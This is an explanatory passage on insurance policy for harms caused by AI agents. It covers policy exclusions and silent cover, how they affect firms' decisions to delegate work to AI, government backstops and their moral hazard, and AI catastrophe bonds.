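Suppose a firm gains $7,000 a year from an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 million of harm to other people, and the law makes the firm pay for all of it. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so society would be better off without the agent. The table shows how much the firm thinks the agent's errors will cost it each year.

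| Insurance | Firm with $500,000 in assets | Firm with $1 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Cover at a fair premium for the agent | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Silent cover at an unchanged premium | $0 | $0 |
| Exclusion the firm knows about | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Exclusion the firm doesn't know about | $0 | $0 |

Each firm delegates when the figure is below $7,000. An exclusion therefore makes a large firm more careful, if it has read its policy. It doesn't stop the small firm from delegating, because that firm can lose only what it has. It also leaves an injured person with half the money at best. Replacing silent cover with fairly priced cover would stop both firms from delegating.

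The arithmetic leaves out fear of ruin. The owner of a small firm may refuse a 1% chance of losing everything even if the average loss is only $5,000. CSIS also points out that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that lack the relevant insurance. If customers began to ask for AI cover specifically, exclusions could slow delegation even among firms willing to operate without it.

Evidence of a slowdown is limited. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, but they attributed this to fear of errors, not a lack of insurance. Broader adoption figures rose while regulators were approving exclusions. That doesn't refute CSIS, since few exclusions may have reached policies by then.

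There is better evidence that firms could be delegating to AI without cover and not know it. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 businesses in six countries, and over 60% of the medium-sized and large ones believed their insurance already covered generative AI. Many may have been right at the time, because the survey reflects the position in early 2025, before ISO's exclusions, but they could lose that cover at a renewal without noticing. Lucas reports that most brokers' clients haven't checked their policies, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that policies that don't mention AI could leave claims in dispute.

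CSIS notes that approval of exclusions varies widely between states. Researchers could therefore properly test whether exclusions affect how much firms delegate to AI, by comparing similar firms in states where insurers began using exclusions early and in states where they began later. They would also have to ask the firms what they believed their policies covered.

Regulators could make insurers state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's did this for cyber risk from 2019, and CSIS wants the same for AI. Such a rule would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but firms would at least know about them.

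### Backstops and catastrophe bonds

A backstop is a government's promise to pay losses above a set amount. The United States created one for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers stopped covering it. CSIS wants Congress to prepare one for AI failures that hit thousands of firms at once.

The case for a government backstop is clearest in the example of 1,000 firms that share one model. If the government pays all losses above $100 million, the insurers need about $99 million of capital rather than $990 million. The premium per policy falls from $89,200 to about $8,900, but each firm still causes $10,000 of expected harm, of which taxpayers bear $9,000.

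That is a subsidy, and it creates moral hazard. Because the premium no longer includes most of the shared loss, firms have less reason to avoid the model everyone else uses, and the developer has less reason to find the defect. The government could instead charge $9,000 per policy for its promise, bringing the total to about $17,900. This is still far below $89,200 because a government can borrow after a disaster and doesn't have to set the money aside beforehand. A backstop can therefore make cover affordable without a subsidy, but only if the government estimates the risk fairly well and collects the charge.

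CSIS suggests that a government backstop would cost nothing if private insurers could cover the losses themselves. That overlooks how a free guarantee could change firms' behavior before anyone makes a claim. CSIS does accept that government money should cover only losses beyond what the industry can pay. Trout and colleagues outline a system in which private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund would add tens of billions. According to CSIS, their report cites evidence that the American terrorism insurance backstop has acted as a subsidy and created moral hazard.

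The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe. A country's nuclear reactors are in known locations, as CSIS observes, but a faulty AI model could cause small losses in thousands of places over several months. Merck and its insurers argued until 2024 over whether a war exclusion applied to the NotPetya attack. A vague definition could lead to the same kind of dispute with far more money at stake.

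Trout and colleagues also recommend considering catastrophe bonds, which would bring in money from private investors. Investors hand over a sum, usually for a few years, and earn a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay claims. A bond can pay out on a measured event, such as a wind speed, rather than on the insurer's own losses. The insurer then still gains from every loss it prevents, so there is little moral hazard, but the payment may not match its losses. An AI bond could pay out if a named model was unavailable for a set number of hours. A bond covering bad advice that a model gave without anyone noticing would be much harder to write.

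Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. An AI catastrophe might well move it, especially if it damaged the largest technology companies. Investors in bonds covering such a catastrophe would then lose money on them just as their shares were falling, so they would want a much higher return for taking that risk.
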